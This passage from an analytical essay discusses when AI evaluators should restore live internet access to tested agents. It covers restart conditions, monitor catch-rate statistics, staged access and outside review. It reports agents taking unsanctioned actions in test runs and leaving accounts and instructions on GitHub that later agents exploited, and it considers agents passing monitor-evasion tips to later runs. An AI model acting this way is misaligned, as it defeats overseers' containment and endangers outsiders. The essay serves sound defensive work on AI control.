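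Sharing tools and practices could lower the cost of containment. AISI already publishes some of its tools, including *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which runs a model's commands in an isolated environment. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI proposes working with developers on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. Shared tools and practices spare a small firm much of the design work, but the firm still needs staff to install updates, run the checks and answer alerts at night.

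Small evaluators could instead bring their tasks to a test environment that a larger body hosts and specialists maintain. This looks like the most practical arrangement for the highest-risk tests, because a few well-staffed facilities are easier to secure than dozens of improvised ones. But a failure at one facility could affect every evaluator that uses it, so the host would need to check each evaluator's run separately and let an outside team attack the facility before anyone uses it.

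## What evidence would justify restoring access

After building containment, an evaluator still has to decide whether it works well enough to put a tested agent back online. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have each stated their conditions for restoring access. A useful condition is one that an organisation could fail to meet, and these three sets of conditions differ a good deal in that respect.

### Three conditions, treated as tests

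AISI's condition is the easiest to test because it consists of named controls. After the July incident, AISI promised, among other things, to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. An outsider could verify this by solving a task using only the systems in scope. Someone with access to AISI's test environment could also check that a monitor is running and stops a forbidden action.

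But a control can be in place and still be too weak. AISI kept agents offline in cyber tests even after making the changes it had promised, so it may be waiting until it finishes the rest of its process or has more evidence that the finished parts work.

Anthropic's condition for restoring access is that its safeguards and monitoring prove reliable. Reliability can be measured, for example as the share of harmful actions the tools stop, but Anthropic does not appear to have set a threshold. One engineer might call a monitor reliable at 95% and another only at 99.99%, which is a large difference over thousands of runs. Outsiders can test tools like these. By July, AISI's Control Red Team was already stress-testing the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, according to AISI's list of posts.

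OpenAI hasn't said which safeguard improvements it is waiting for, so it could restore access at any time and say its condition had been met. Outsiders could check that claim if OpenAI published what evidence a safety case for live access would have to contain.

| Organisation | What it is waiting for | What would count as failure | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Named controls | A control is missing, or doesn't work when someone tries it | Permission to inspect and attack the test environment |
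| Anthropic | Reliable safeguards and monitoring | Too many misses on unfamiliar cases, once Anthropic sets a limit | A fixed version of the tools, and test cases that Anthropic hasn't seen |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that justify wider access | Nothing stated | The criteria, then access to the systems |

Nobody can check any of this from published statements alone. The commentary in SC Media proposes a record of each run, which would include the date, the version of the test environment, the network policy actually in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguard settings, and whether other customers shared the environment. A reviewer with these records could at least establish which runs were offline.

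### What has appeared since October

None of the three organisations appears to have announced a return to live access by early December 2026. As Mathur reports, the Zero Energy results that AISI published on 1 December still came from offline runs.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that on 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models. "Resumed" here means that AISI had regained access to the models, which does not show whether the models had regained access to the internet.

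The closest thing to published restart criteria is a set of ten voluntary practices issued on 16 October by the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's term). Under these practices, an operator should confirm that its monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. It should also bring in independent auditors, and resume only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

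The equipment checks can be passed or failed, since an allowlist either blocks a forbidden destination or doesn't. The leaders' satisfaction is a judgment, and The Vanguard USA gives no number to guide it. The practices cover restarting after incidents in general, so an operator could follow all of them while keeping its agents offline. But they assume some agents will need a connection, which should run through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway.

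### What the replay test shows

One published result bears directly on Anthropic's condition. According to ANI, the company's new web tools blocked every case it had disclosed in October. Blocking known cases is a minimum requirement, similar to passing the regression tests that software engineers run to make sure an old fault hasn't come back. But Anthropic may have designed the tools around the cases it already knew. For example, a tool that recognises popular URL shorteners would pass on the old cases but might miss a model that found some other kind of redirect.

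The incidents are the ones Anthropic managed to find, not a random sample of everything that could go wrong. Even if they were a random sample, a perfect score on a small number of them would leave a lot of doubt. For example, if there were ten distinct cases, a tool that stops only 74% of harmful actions would still block all ten about 5% of the time, so the result couldn't rule out a tool that misses one action in four.

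Replaying only bad cases also can't reveal how often the tools block legitimate work. A filter that stopped everything would have a perfect score.

A replay may also stop too early. If the test ends when a tool blocks an action, nobody learns whether the model would have tried something else. According to Kumari, Anthropic made a similar criticism of single-prompt safety tests in a paper dated 13 November, and called for tests that follow how a model responds as a conversation develops. A better test of blocking tools would let the agent carry on for hours after the first block, on a simulated internet.

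Anthropic could get stronger evidence with fairly little effort. It is still reviewing transcripts and has promised to report further cases. If it froze the tools now, every case it found later would be a fair test, because nobody could have designed the tools around that case. AISI could supply transcripts from its own incident, and outside red-teamers could invent cases without knowing how the tools work.

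### How many clean runs it takes

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs in AISI's July test, about 21%. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an evaluator repeats the test with a monitor that stops 95% of such runs before they affect anyone. The chance that a given run gets past the monitor is then

9/43 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0105

or about 1%. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one miss is

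1 − (1 − 0.0105)^100 ≈ 0.65

or 65%. Better monitors help a great deal, but less than one might hope over the thousands of runs that can precede a release.

| Share of bad runs the monitor stops | Chance of at least one miss in 100 runs | Chance of at least one miss in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 19% | More than 99% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 47% |

These figures depend on the 21% estimate, which comes from only 43 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, and the 65% could therefore be anywhere from about 39% to 83%. Faulty prompts in some of AISI's runs probably raised the rate, and a better-trained model should have a lower one.

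An evaluator would more naturally ask how many clean runs would show that the system is safe enough. If the true rate of bad runs were 1%, the chance that *n* runs would all be clean would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 clean runs in a row support the claim that the rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. AISI's 122 runs, had all of them been clean, would have supported only a rate below about 2.4%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 clean runs.

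A large evaluator could afford these runs. At $168 per run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and 2,995 runs about $500,000.

The evaluator has to fix the rules before testing starts. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would still have at least one bad run in 299 about a quarter of the time. After such a failure, people will be tempted to make a small change and try again. But a system with a true rate of 1% passes about one attempt in 20 by luck, and has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The evaluator could instead plan from the start for a longer test that allows one bad run, which takes 473 runs to support the same claim.

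The evaluator also needs a way to know whether a run was clean. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for months, so that run would have counted as clean at the time. If the monitor being tested also counts the clean runs, the results will leave out anything it misses. It would be fairer to base the count on a separate record of all traffic leaving the sandbox, which people check afterwards.

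### Why the July runs don't fit the formula

The calculation assumes that runs are independent. In July they weren't, because later agents found and used the accounts and instructions that one agent had left on GitHub. An agent that had learned how to get past a monitor could leave that information there too, and a monitor that had caught 95% of bad runs might then catch almost none.

A clean record is weaker evidence when the runs aren't independent. As an extreme case, suppose an evaluator performs 300 runs in 30 batches of ten, and the other nine agents in each batch copy whatever the first one does. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations. If all of them are clean, they support a misbehaviour rate below about 9.5%, whereas 300 independent clean runs would support a rate below about 1%. Real agents would copy one another less faithfully, so the correct bound would fall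 between these figures. The evaluator can't determine where from clean runs alone, because they don't show how misbehaviour spreads.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of one run passing information to another by giving each run a fresh machine, new credentials and no shared place to write. This is simple offline. With live access, a model could leave information for later runs on any public page that accepts comments, so evaluators would have to search for it and remove it between runs.

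The formula also assumes that the model stays the same. Three hundred clean runs with GPT-5.6 Sol would provide little evidence about the Astra models, which solved AISI's Zero Energy range when Sol could not and might exploit routes that Sol never found. A larger computing budget or a new scaffold can also help the same model find routes it missed before.

The choice of test tasks also matters. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set as the ones they tested, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. The same limit presumably applies to good conduct, so clean runs on solvable CTF tasks wouldn't predict how a model behaves on impossible ones, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

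Evidence for restoring access applies only to the model, set-up and family of tasks tested, so testers should collect new evidence for each new model. This may be the most inconvenient statistical requirement for developers that release models every few weeks.

### Returning in stages

Evaluators could restore access a little at a time and collect evidence at each step. Diario TI favours a staged approach that would require an explicit list of destinations and human approval of actions before an agent used any outside system. The US practices add the monitored gateway, and Hurel and colleagues add the principle that access should be time-limited. The following proposal combines these ideas and assumes that the evaluator has already tested its controls offline.

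| Stage | What the agent may do | What a clean record would support | What it leaves open | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Open public pages through a gateway that blocks forms, sign-ins and uploads | The gateway holds against this model on these tasks | How the agent acts when it can change things | Any traffic gets around the gateway |
| Named destinations | Sign in, post and upload on services whose owners have agreed | The agent stays within the agreed limits, or the monitor stops it | How the agent treats people who haven't agreed | The agent reaches an unlisted system, or the monitor misses a harmful action on a listed one |
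| Wider access | Reach other sites, with a person approving anything beyond reading | How often problems occur under near-normal conditions | Rare events, new kinds of task, later models | An unapproved action reaches an outsider, or the monitor goes down |

A read-only connection is hard to build because even a request for a page can carry data out or trigger a fault on a badly written server. The gateway could refuse any web address the agent composed itself and open only links from search results or pages the agent had already fetched. It would also have to limit what the agent can put in a search. These limits would hinder some legitimate research, but at this stage the evaluator is mainly testing the gateway.

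The read-only stage could also provide good evidence about the monitor. If a model tried something forbidden in 21% of runs, 299 runs would contain about 63 with an attempt. If the monitor stopped 59 out of 59 attempts, that would support a catch rate above 95%, with 95% confidence. A model that misbehaved in only 2% of runs would produce about six attempts, far too few to judge the monitor. The less often a model misbehaves, the more the evaluator has to rely on planted misconduct to test the monitor.

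Named destinations let an agent act on real services without surprising anyone. An evaluator could arrange with a code-hosting company to set up a project, staff it with maintainers who had agreed to take part, and let the agent submit code there. It could also plant canaries, decoys such as a fake password that raise an alarm when used. The Vanguard USA lists canaries among the US agencies' suggestions for spotting agents that have gone beyond their bounds.

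Wider access is the only stage that exposes people who never agreed to take part. Clean runs at the earlier stages can't show that it is safe, however many there are, because the agent has had no opportunity to deal with strangers. The remaining risk may be acceptable for an ordinary model with its safeguards on. For cyber tests with the filters off, a sensible evaluator might stop at named destinations, unless it had a question it couldn't answer by testing with volunteers and named services.

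When a stopping rule applies, the evaluator should end every run, not just the one that failed, since other agents may have found the same gap. It should then fix the fault, return to the previous stage and restart the count of clean runs from zero, because the earlier ones were done on a different system from the repaired one.

### Who should judge

The organisation that runs the test knows its systems best and holds the logs. It also wants results, and after an incident it wants to look careful. A developer testing its own model also wants to sell it. Kumari notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models.

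Conrad Stosz, an expert who contributed to the report by Hurel and colleagues, has called for independent verification. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as British prime minister, makes a related point in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." He thinks democratic institutions should do that job. AISI is such an institution, but the July incident was its own, so if it alone decides when its agents may go back online, it will also be judging its own work.

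AISI has accepted part of this argument by planning a review with METR, though the two were still working out its scope when AISI announced the review. A review of what happened in July would explain the failure, but it wouldn't establish that the new controls work. METR would have to examine the current environment and try to break it to establish that.

Hurel and colleagues cite three functions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives to outside assessors: confirming that a developer's own evaluations are sound, testing its claims with independent methods, and adding skills the developer lacks. For live access, an assessor would confirm the evaluator's work by reading its records and repeating its arithmetic. To test independently, the assessor would attack the gateway with methods the evaluator hadn't chosen, which takes longer but is much more likely to reveal a route nobody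 had thought of.

Outside reviewers have weaknesses too. SC Media's commentary warns that "independence alone does not create assurance", since a competent outside tester can still have a faulty configuration, and Irregular was an outside tester. Reviewers also depend on governments and companies for access, and Washington blocked AISI's. Funding varies between reviewers as well. The Indian Express reports that AISI has £360 million of government backing, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

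A common standard would at least stop each reviewer from inventing a pass mark. AISI's 12 October paper on technical practice could be a starting point. In it, AISI says that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that dangers now emerge while developers are still building their models. It also lists the controls it considers most urgent. A shared standard for live access would also need to state the tolerable rate of bad runs, the number of runs required to show it, and the changes that would invalidate the result.

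Reporting rules could supply some of the evidence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Narayan announced planned changes to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on the day AISI published its paper. The changes would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and proper review of serious AI incidents. A near miss, such as an agent trying and failing to email a stranger, is particularly useful because it provides evidence about both the model and the barrier without harming anyone. If evaluators pooled records of near misses, with details of each set-up, they could learn about rare failures much sooner than any one evaluator could alone.

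The most defensible arrangement would divide the work between the evaluator, an outside body and the developer. The evaluator would publish its rules, then collect the evidence under them. The outside body would try to break the controls and report publicly whether they met those rules, omitting details that would help an attacker. A named senior official at the evaluator would then approve or refuse access for a limited period and be accountable for the decision. The developer would supply the model and the information reviewers need, but would have no vote on whether its model goes online.
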